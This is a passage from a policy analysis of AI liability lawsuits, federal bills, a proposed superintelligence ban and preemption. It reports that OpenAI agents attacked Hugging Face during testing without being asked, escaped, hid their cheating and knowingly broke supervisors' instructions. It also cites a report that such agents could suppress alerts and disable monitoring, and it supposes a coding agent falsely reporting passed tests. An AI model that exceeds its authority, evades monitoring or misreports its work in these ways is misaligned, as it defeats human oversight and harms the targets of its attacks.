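State attorneys general have an easier route because every state bans unfair or deceptive business practices. These laws often impose a penalty for each violation and frequently do not require proof that particular people lost anything, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). In Florida's suit, the penalty is up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). If a court counted each misled user as a violation, misleading 100,000 users would cost OpenAI up to $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

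Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed that suit on June 1, 2026. It was the first by a state against OpenAI, and it names Altman personally. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit'*, Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to children while hiding its dangers, and cites Adam Raine's death as an example. The ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, gross negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. He has also opened a criminal investigation into the company over the university shooting.

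The two sides spent the summer arguing over which court should hear the case. By July it was before Judge Aileen Cannon in federal court, but Uthmeier wanted it back in Highlands County (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court*, 2026). A federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). This was a useful win for Florida because companies often prefer federal courts, but it did not settle whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

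On September 28, Uthmeier asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. No ruling seems to have been reported since.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Republicans hold the attorney general's office in all but Arizona. The states allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped some users plan attacks. Arizona also alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to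 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

The states' suits against OpenAI are mainly consumer protection suits, so much may depend on whether the company told the truth about its product. The states are following a method that worked against Meta. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and in August 2026 a judge added $567 million, Newsroom America reported. Meta also agreed that month to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims from nearly every state. Forty-two attorneys general began that case. Far fewer began the suits against OpenAI, but 42 states led by New York are investigating the company.

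OpenAI points to the teenagers' version of ChatGPT it introduced in August, with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide. Many of the states' allegations may concern earlier events. But Common Sense Media, a group that rates media for children, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). OpenAI also wants rules that apply to the whole industry. This argument has some merit, because a judgment against OpenAI would not bind a rival that sells a similar chatbot.

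Some of the October suits go well beyond chatbots. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that the states want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. To enforce such an order, a judge would have to decide what "aligned" means and which tests prove it. Liability appeals to many people because it does not need a regulator to write technical rules, but an order like this would make a trial judge write them, probably with less expert help than a federal office would have.

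### California's suit over the July break-in

California's November 16 suit concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during testing. No customer asked for the attack, so OpenAI cannot blame a user.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has to show that OpenAI was at fault, and he concentrates on what it knew. He alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out during experiments, after assuring the public that it tests under strict control. He also alleges that it missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped, broke its internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

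One of Bonta's two claims is public nuisance, which does not require him to name each victim. Prosecutors used to bring such claims over polluted rivers and blocked roads, and courts disagree about how far to extend them. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. California is therefore a fairly favorable state for Bonta's claim, although software tests are very different from lead paint.

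Since January 1, 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who develops, modifies or uses an AI system from defending a suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If this is true, it exposes a weakness in the case for liability, because the superior knowledge that makes a developer the right party to hold responsible also helps it hide what went wrong. A lawsuit may fix part of this, because a judge can order a company to hand over documents and penalize it for refusing.

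### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC began with companion chatbots. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measured and limited harm to children. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

In mid-October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and the company warned that the investigation could be costly and might change how it designs its models. The commission does not seem to have filed a case against either developer over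 these incidents.

A federal case could cover the whole country, but the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It has to obtain an order and can then seek penalties if the company violates the order. A developer could therefore mislead the public about a dangerous model once and pay much less to the FTC than to a state like Florida.

### The liability bills

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would settle the argument over whether a chatbot is a product by classifying AI systems as products. It would let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises. States could keep stronger protections.

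Senator Marsha Blackburn included the Durbin-Hawley bill in the Trump America AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that she released on March 18, 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the liability rules would let people sue developers for property damage, physical injury, financial loss, reputational harm or psychological anguish. They would normally need to point to a reasonable alternative design, unless the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable."

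The draft would also treat a business as a developer if it substantially modified a model or intentionally misused it. If two companies contributed to an injury, the victim could collect the full amount from either. The widow in the heart medicine example could then recover everything from a rich developer even if the small clinic that had adapted the developer's chatbot was bankrupt. Companies could not use their terms of service to escape these duties.

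Blackburn would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers. They would have to take reasonable care in designing and running chatbots to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and the FTC could treat a failure to do so as an unfair or deceptive practice. The Senate talks between Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar also involved a duty of care, but for catastrophic risks. Blackburn's would cover everyday harms, such as those caused by bad medical advice.

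For advanced models, her draft relies on testing as well as lawsuits. Developers that refused to take part in evaluations run by the Department of Energy could owe at least $1 million a day. She presented the draft as a way to carry out Trump's call for a single national rule. Yet two days later, the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers when other people use their models to break the law.

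### Children and chatbots

Several bills would make companies responsible for a narrower set of harms, those to children, on which more legislators agree. Besides requiring age checks, Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots for minors and make it a crime to offer chatbots that solicit minors for sexually explicit conduct or encourage suicide, with fines of up to $100,000 per offense. Blackburn's draft contains a version of the GUARD Act.

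The older Kids Online Safety Act, which Blackburn also included, would give online platforms a duty of care to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders and suicidal behavior. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a weaker version in early 2026. It replaced the duty with a requirement to have policies against a shorter list of harms, Roll Call reported. A company with a written policy could satisfy the House version even if its product hurt children, whereas a duty of care would let a court consider whether the policy was any good.

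California has gone further than Congress with SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to software. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 but vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill, because he thought it might amount to banning minors from using chatbots.

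An age check costs a large developer little compared with a suit like Garcia's. It does much less to prevent harm from a model that can attack a computer network, so success with the child safety bills would not necessarily make frontier models safer.

### Safe harbors

Developers worry that unlimited liability will punish them even when they have done everything experts advised. A safe harbor protects a company that has met stated conditions. Supporters argue that it gives companies a clear reason to meet those conditions, while a vague threat of lawsuits may only lead them to hire more lawyers.

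Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from many suits when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their model to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model so that professionals could judge its limits. A developer that acted recklessly would lose the protection.

California's SB 813, also from 2025, would have let state-licensed private bodies certify developers' safety practices. A certified developer could have used its certification as a defense in injury lawsuits. The nonprofit Fathom promoted the idea, but the bill did not pass.

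An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected a frontier developer from liability for the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or for at least $1 billion in property damage, if the company had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Illinois enacted a different frontier bill, SB 315, in July.

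Whether a safe harbor is worth having depends on its conditions. Those in SB 3444 were little more than the reports that California already requires, and the developer would have chosen most of what they contained. A careless company could have gained protection from the largest possible claims by publishing a weak plan. A stricter safe harbor would need a regulator to decide which tests and safeguards were good enough, and liability was supposed to make that regulator unnecessary.

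### When the damage is larger than the company

The economic case for liability assumes that a company can pay for the harm it causes. That assumption would fail if, for example, releasing a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage and the developer could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt.

The expected harm is $100 billion divided by 1,000, or $100 million. The developer's expected payment is only $10 million, because bankruptcy wipes out the rest of its debt. The developer therefore ignores 90 percent of the expected harm, even if the courts work perfectly. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the expected payment would fall to $5 million.

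If a $30 million safeguard would remove the risk completely, society would gain $70 million from it on average. But the developer would spend $30 million to save $10 million, so it would have a financial reason to leave the safeguard out. A high stock market value might not change that incentive much, because investors value a developer mainly for its future sales, which could vanish after a disaster, just when victims needed compensation.

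Weil supports compulsory insurance as one remedy. If the developer had to buy $100 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $100 million, plus the insurer's costs. The insurer could offer to waive most of the premium if the company installed the $30 million safeguard, and the company would install it. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the model, since its own money would be at risk.

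But insurance only helps if insurers are willing to sell it. They set prices from past losses, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. One model's failure could also hit thousands of customers at once, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Nuclear power is the nearest precedent. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide only about $16 billion, less than a sixth of the damage in the example, and federal law caps the operators' liability at that level.

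Weil's other remedy is punitive damages, a sum beyond the victim's loss, for near misses. If a model caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would make the company pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. The Hugging Face attack might be a suitable case, since the known damage was modest but agents with the same skills could have attacked a hospital or a power company.

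However, the punitive damages required would probably exceed what the Constitution allows. Suppose the model in the example also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $5 million accident that exposes the same fault. To make the developer take account of the missing $90 million, the court would have to add $9 billion in punitive damages, 1,800 times the victim's loss. The Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. Here, nine times the compensation would be $45 million, and a 1 in 100 chance of paying that would add $450,000 to the developer's expected losses, or half a percent of the missing $90 million.

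Supporters can reply that the Court has sometimes let judges consider the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case. The jury in Weil's near-miss case would also have to estimate the odds of a disaster that never happened, based on conflicting estimates from each side's paid experts.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) treats liability as a useful addition to regulation but not a substitute for it. The example supports this view. When a developer can afford to pay for an injury, such as a wrongful death, liability may encourage nearly the right amount of care. For the disasters that most worry the sponsors of the frontier bills, liability leaves most of the expected harm out of the developer's calculation unless insurance or very large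 punitive awards make up the difference, and neither is available yet on the scale required.

### Causation, free speech and Section 230

Even when a developer can afford to pay, the victim has to show that the model caused the injury. In one of the Florida State University cases, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts often hold that a defendant is not responsible for harm caused by another person's crime unless the defendant could have foreseen it. The victim's family also has to address the possibility that the attack would have happened without ChatGPT, since a search engine can supply many of the same facts.

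The strength of this objection depends on the harm. If a chatbot gives someone a fact that thousands of websites also contain, its developer has a good defense. That defense is weaker if the conversation lasted for weeks and the user's intentions became plain. When a developer's own agents attack a company, they cause the damage directly, without a human criminal in between, and they may leave a detailed record of what they did. Lawsuits will probably work least well for harm that many models cause together, such as a flood of convincing fraud, because no victim could show which model was responsible.

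As a separate defense, OpenAI will probably argue that the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT writes, as Meta argued for its platforms. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University has replied that the amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Conway left the question open in *Garcia*. A court could accept that people have a right to receive a chatbot's answers and still allow suits over missing age checks or features designed to keep children talking.

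The states' deception claims partly avoid the problem because they are about OpenAI's own statements, and the First Amendment does not protect a company that lies to customers about its product. But an attorney general cannot use a deception claim against a developer that openly admits its model is dangerous. An order dictating what a chatbot may discuss would also be much easier to challenge than a fine for false advertising.

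Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbor on a social network, the neighbor can normally sue the user but not the network. The protection does not cover a service that helped create the information. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so its developer seems to be a creator. The developer could argue that the model only rearranges its users' requests and other people's writing, but this is more plausible for a short summary of a web page than for months of intimate conversation.

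Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*, and there is still little case law on how the section applies to generative AI. Blackburn's draft would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. That would remove the doubt about chatbots, but it would also expose every forum and review site to suits over what its users write. Adding a sentence to Section 230 that excludes text generated by a company's own model would remove the same doubt with much less disruption.

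## The case for a ban or a pause

An auditor can tell a company to fix a weak safeguard before its next release, and a court can make the company pay for damage. Neither would help much if an AI system escaped human control and could stop people from shutting it down. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want to ban companies from building superintelligence, usually defined as AI that far surpasses people at most kinds of thinking.

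Engineers made boilers and airliners safer largely by studying accidents. Supporters of a ban argue that nobody could do this with superintelligence, because the first serious failure might be permanent. If Congress bans a technology that turns out to be safe, a later Congress can lift the ban. People might die during the delay of diseases that the technology could have helped cure, but that harm is limited, while the harm from losing human control might not be.

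The July attack on Hugging Face gives this argument some support. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. The attack shows that a leading developer can lose control of its models during a test. It is weaker evidence that a system could escape permanently, since the attack ended within days.

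Supporters also argue that companies can't stop on their own. Suppose two developers each think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of disaster. If one stops, the other may build it anyway, so the danger hardly falls and the cautious company loses its customers. Both may therefore continue even if both would rather stop, but a law could stop all the American companies at once. Some executives have described a similar dilemma. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar in February, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office.

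Some of the industry's employees back the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Their support shows that some people in the industry share the fear, but it does not establish how likely a disaster is.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

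Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

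The first definition is narrower than the one the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, announced three weeks earlier. The definition in their early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would have covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. A model that equals people at many tasks could have met that test long before it surpassed them at most.

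Even the narrower definition is hard to apply, because the result depends on which humans a court compares the system with. If a model beat the average adult at 80 of 100 varied tasks and the best specialist at 30, it would be superintelligent by the first comparison but not by the second. The other definition is a problem because nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow humanity.

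The bill would therefore also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which it defines as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and a system with any one of them would be banned. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. This gives officials signs to look for before anyone builds a superintelligence, but it also makes the ban much broader.

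Separately, the bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in most frontier bills. Work on smaller systems could continue, and Casar has stressed that the bill would not pause all AI.

The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. That could take a long time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau did not have a director until January 2012. The president would also have a lot of control over the pause, and could prolong it by leaving jobs in the department empty or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

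After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, officials would have to find that a particular model was dangerous before they could issue an emergency order.

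Some violations of the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could bring up to 20 years in prison. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, according to Reason. The maximum penalty for a company would be for a court to dissolve it, according to a blog post about the bill (Ganglani, 2026). The threat of dissolution would deter a rich developer far more than California's $1 million fines.

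An earlier bill, Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, also defines superintelligence, but it would set up a program in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced systems. The program would give officials evidence about how close developers are to superintelligence, while Sanders and Casar think the government already knows enough to stop them.

### Would a coding agent be illegal?

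AI companies already use coding agents in their research. A scientist might ask one to find a faster way to train a small model, and overnight the agent would edit the training code, run 40 experiments and write a report on the best result. The table compares this agent with five of the precursor traits that Reason and Roll Call describe.

| Precursor trait | Would the agent have it? |
|---|---|
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development | Probably, if automating part of the work is enough |
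| Can get around restrictions to hack into computers | Possibly, since the skills for fixing security flaws also help in exploiting them |
| Can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Depends on the underlying model and its safeguards |
| Can deceive humans | Probably, if falsely reporting that a test passed is enough |
| Can modify its own functions | Possibly, if it can edit the software that runs it |

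The company's lawyers would argue that the agent lacks the first trait, because the bill refers to automating "the process" of AI research, and the scientist still chose the question and will judge the answer. Only a system that did the whole job would then count. But the clause also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" the process, and it doesn't specify how much acceleration that requires. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, 30 of them spent on coding, and the agent cuts the coding to three hours. A prosecutor would point out that the agent made the coding ten times faster. The company would reply that the whole project still takes 73 hours, so the team finishes about 37 percent more projects in the same time.

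The clause also depends on what a system can do, regardless of how its owner uses it. A bank that used the same agent only to repair its payment software would still be deploying a system with a banned capacity. If the model's weights were public, anyone who downloaded them could possess such a system.

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier developers build today, citing the sponsors' own statements. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits. Ganglani writes that no current system meets the bill's definition of superintelligence, but this does not rebut Reason's argument, because a system can have a precursor trait without being superintelligent.

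The sponsors do not seem to have answered this criticism directly. They could reply that the bill is meant to cover today's most dangerous models, since they want to pause that work. But if the precursor ban covers nearly every advanced model, the new department would have almost nothing left to charter, and a judge might read the clause narrowly for that reason. An engineer facing 20 years in prison would also argue that the clause is too vague to tell people what it forbids, and courts can strike down a criminal law on that ground.

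Better drafting could fix much of this. The department could publish a test for each trait, set a score above which a system is illegal, and give companies time to withdraw a system before anyone faced prosecution. Researchers would still have to design tests that companies couldn't easily game.

### A ban on recursive self-improvement

Casar has also suggested a much narrower law. In early November he posted "Ban RSI," referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. If each generation arrived faster than the last, AI's abilities could grow more quickly than people could test them. In an interview released on November 11, he said a "skinny bill" on this one subject would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes, Reason reported. He does not seem to have published a draft of the bill.

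A day before Casar's post, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The estimate covers only one company and only well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to automate. It suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but not that the process could continue without people.

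Senator John Hickenlooper raised the same idea in his November 19 letter to the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader. He asked them to "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement" to keep AI systems from "autonomously advancing beyond our ability to control them," according to his office. He did not commit to a ban or say what it would cover.

The word "autonomously" could determine whether the overnight coding agent is legal. A ban on autonomous self-improvement would probably allow it, because a scientist gives it a task and reviews the result. The precursor clause, which covers AI that merely speeds up human research, might prohibit it. When asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill, which uses the term only once and never defines it.

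A skinny bill would need its own definition, and companies would look for ways around it. If the law required a human to approve each new generation of a model, a company could have an employee approve plans without understanding them. Congress could instead require a named researcher to explain in writing what an AI system had changed and why the change was safe, before the company used the result to train another model. Inspectors could check those records, but they would need access to the company's internal work, because a developer could improve its models for months without releasing anything.

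### What the companies proposed on November 30

On November 30, Anthropic and OpenAI made separate proposals for slowing down. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model act as people intend). Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, which is a mild, voluntary version of the limit Casar wants.

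A six-week delay at one company may not achieve much by itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That figure comes from a model of an uncertain future, but a small effect is plausible because the company's research would continue and its rivals would keep training.

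OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want the leading developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits could therefore rise over time, unlike the permanent ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar propose. Still, Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

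OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring a model's ability by its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Perplexity is easy to calculate and avoids arguments over which tasks belong on a test. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it much better at a job such as hacking without improving its text prediction.

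Unlike these proposals, a statute would bind companies that refused to join, and it would still apply when a delay became expensive. Casar said that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry." A statute could also let inspectors demand records and courts punish companies for false ones. It could protect companies from antitrust claims, which they might face if they agreed among themselves to hold back products.

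On the other hand, Anthropic could delay its training run without waiting for 60 senators and the president. Companies can also correct a bad rule quickly. Kaplan published his objections to perplexity four days after OpenAI proposed it, before anyone had adopted it. If Congress had written perplexity into law, developers might have spent years under a limit that missed the most dangerous abilities. A sensible statute would let an agency choose the measure and require it to update the tests, though companies would then have to trust the agency to keep up.

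### If other countries continue

President Trump is far from supporting a ban. In September he said, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," and added that the United States was far ahead of China, according to Roll Call. He prefers the term "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and on September 29 he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new name would not make today's systems illegal under the Sanders bill, which has its own definition.

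Critics say an American pause would let China catch up. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* made this objection to an earlier Sanders proposal, arguing that China was not slowing down. If so, the world might still get superintelligence, only later and from a government that Americans can't vote out. The objection is strong against a long pause but weaker against a short one, because a country a year ahead can stop for three months and still lead. The Sanders bill sets no maximum length for its pause, so nobody can say in advance how much of the lead it would use up.

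Sanders and Casar answer that the United States should pursue a treaty at the same time. Their bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with President Xi Jinping. On the day the sponsors introduced the bill, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act, according to Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked for a more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards."

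A treaty would have to let each side check what the other was doing. The largest training runs need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors would have physical sites to visit. They would find it much harder to detect a more efficient training method, which a small team could develop on ordinary research computers. A ban on recursive self-improvement would be harder still to verify, because a data center where AI systems are doing AI research might look much like one serving customers.

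The bill would start the American pause immediately and seek the treaty afterward. This could show China that the United States was serious, but American negotiators could no longer offer to pause in exchange for a Chinese pause. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who wants an "enforceable, verifiable" deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach." Congress could instead write a pause that began only when China accepted the same limits and let inspectors in. That would come closer to what Hassabis and Amodei said they would support, but it would leave American developers free to continue for as long as the talks lasted.

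## Should federal law replace state law?

People who want a light national rule and people who want a strong federal regulator both want Congress to act, but they disagree about what should then happen to the laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed. The dispute is partly legal, because the Constitution limits who can displace a state law and how. The rest is about policy, and much of it depends on how much it costs a developer to follow several states' rules at once.

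### Why the president needs Congress

The clause that makes federal law supreme covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but does not mention executive orders. An order can displace a state law only if the president is using a power that the Constitution or a statute provides.

The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States violated the treaty rights of 51 Mexican citizens sentenced to death by American states. President George W. Bush directed state courts to reconsider their cases. Texas refused, and the justices sided with Texas because Congress had passed no law making the international ruling binding. The decision is probably why Trump's December 2025 order sent federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court instead of declaring the laws void.

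Federal agencies face a similar limit. When the Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules, it also tried to stop states from adopting their own. A federal appeals court struck down that blanket ban in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), reasoning that the commission could not block state rules in an area where it had said it lacked authority. If the commission adopted the AI disclosure standard that Trump asked it to consider, states would probably cite that case.

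Congress has much more power to replace state law. Training a model and selling access to it across the country is interstate commerce, which Congress may regulate. For example, it could require developers to report incidents within 72 hours and bar states from setting a different deadline.

A federal law that only forbids state laws is more open to constitutional challenge because of *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). New Jersey wanted to allow sports betting, and the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 federal law that barred most states from authorizing it. The justices held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order a state legislature to pass a law or refrain from passing one. A preemption clause is valid only if its effect is to regulate private parties, whatever its wording.

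Opponents of the 2025 moratorium could have argued that it broke this rule, since it barred states from enforcing their AI laws and imposed no requirements on developers. Supporters had a good reply in *Murphy*, where the Court said that a 1978 law forbidding states to regulate airline prices and routes was proper preemption because it gives airlines a right to set their own. A moratorium could give developers a similar right to build models without state interference, and careful drafters would state that right in the text.

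The House bills of June and July 2026 mostly avoid the problem by putting federal duties on developers. The July bill also lets state attorneys general choose whether to help enforce those duties. Congress could not have required their help, because the *Murphy* rule also prevents it from ordering state officials to enforce federal law.

### Lawsuits against state AI laws

Until Congress acts, a company challenging a state AI law has to argue that it violates the Constitution or existing federal law. Trump's order suggests the argument that some state laws regulate business beyond the state's borders, but the Supreme Court made that argument much harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

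The case concerned a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so producers said California was in effect regulating farms in places like Iowa. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it has large effects elsewhere, and a five-justice majority ruled against the producers.

A company can still win by showing that a state favors its own businesses over outsiders. That would be difficult with SB 53, California's frontier law, which applies the same duties to developers in Texas and San Francisco and burdens several of California's largest companies. A company can also argue that a law's burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. Six justices in *Ross* preserved that test, but a developer would need evidence of the burden. *Ross* concerns what states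 may do when Congress has not legislated, so it does not stop Congress from displacing the same law later.

The First Amendment may give developers a better argument, because most of what the frontier laws require is disclosure. Courts usually let a state make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. They are much more skeptical when the state makes a company give an opinion. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. That year it also blocked another California law's requirement that companies assess how their services might expose children to harmful content, even though the companies would have given those assessments to the state privately.

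A developer could argue that a forecast of catastrophic risk is also a disputed opinion. California could answer that SB 53 concerns physical danger from a product, so the disclosures it requires are more like a drug label than a policy on hate speech. The state's case seems stronger for incident reports, which describe events, than for risk assessments, which involve prediction.

But the First Amendment restricts Congress as well as the states. If a court held that California could not make a developer publish a safety framework, the same reasoning would threaten the federal frontier bills that require one. The argument is therefore a reason to have fewer disclosure rules, and gives little support to making them federal.

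xAI has brought two of the main cases so far. In December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The company argued that the summaries would reveal trade secrets and that the state was forcing it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That was a setback for xAI, though not a final ruling.

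The following month xAI sued Colorado over its law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case. Colorado's definition of discrimination left out efforts to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. The department argued that this exception violated the Fourteenth Amendment by treating people unequally. Colorado legislators replaced the law with a narrower one in May, and the case does not seem to have produced a ruling on whether the original was constitutional.

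The federal government's legal argument in Colorado would not help much against SB 53, because that law has nothing to do with race or sex. As of early December 2026, neither the Justice Department's task force nor any developer appears to have asked a court to strike down any of the three frontier laws. A developer that already publishes a safety framework would struggle to show that being required to publish one harms it much.

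### What several sets of rules cost

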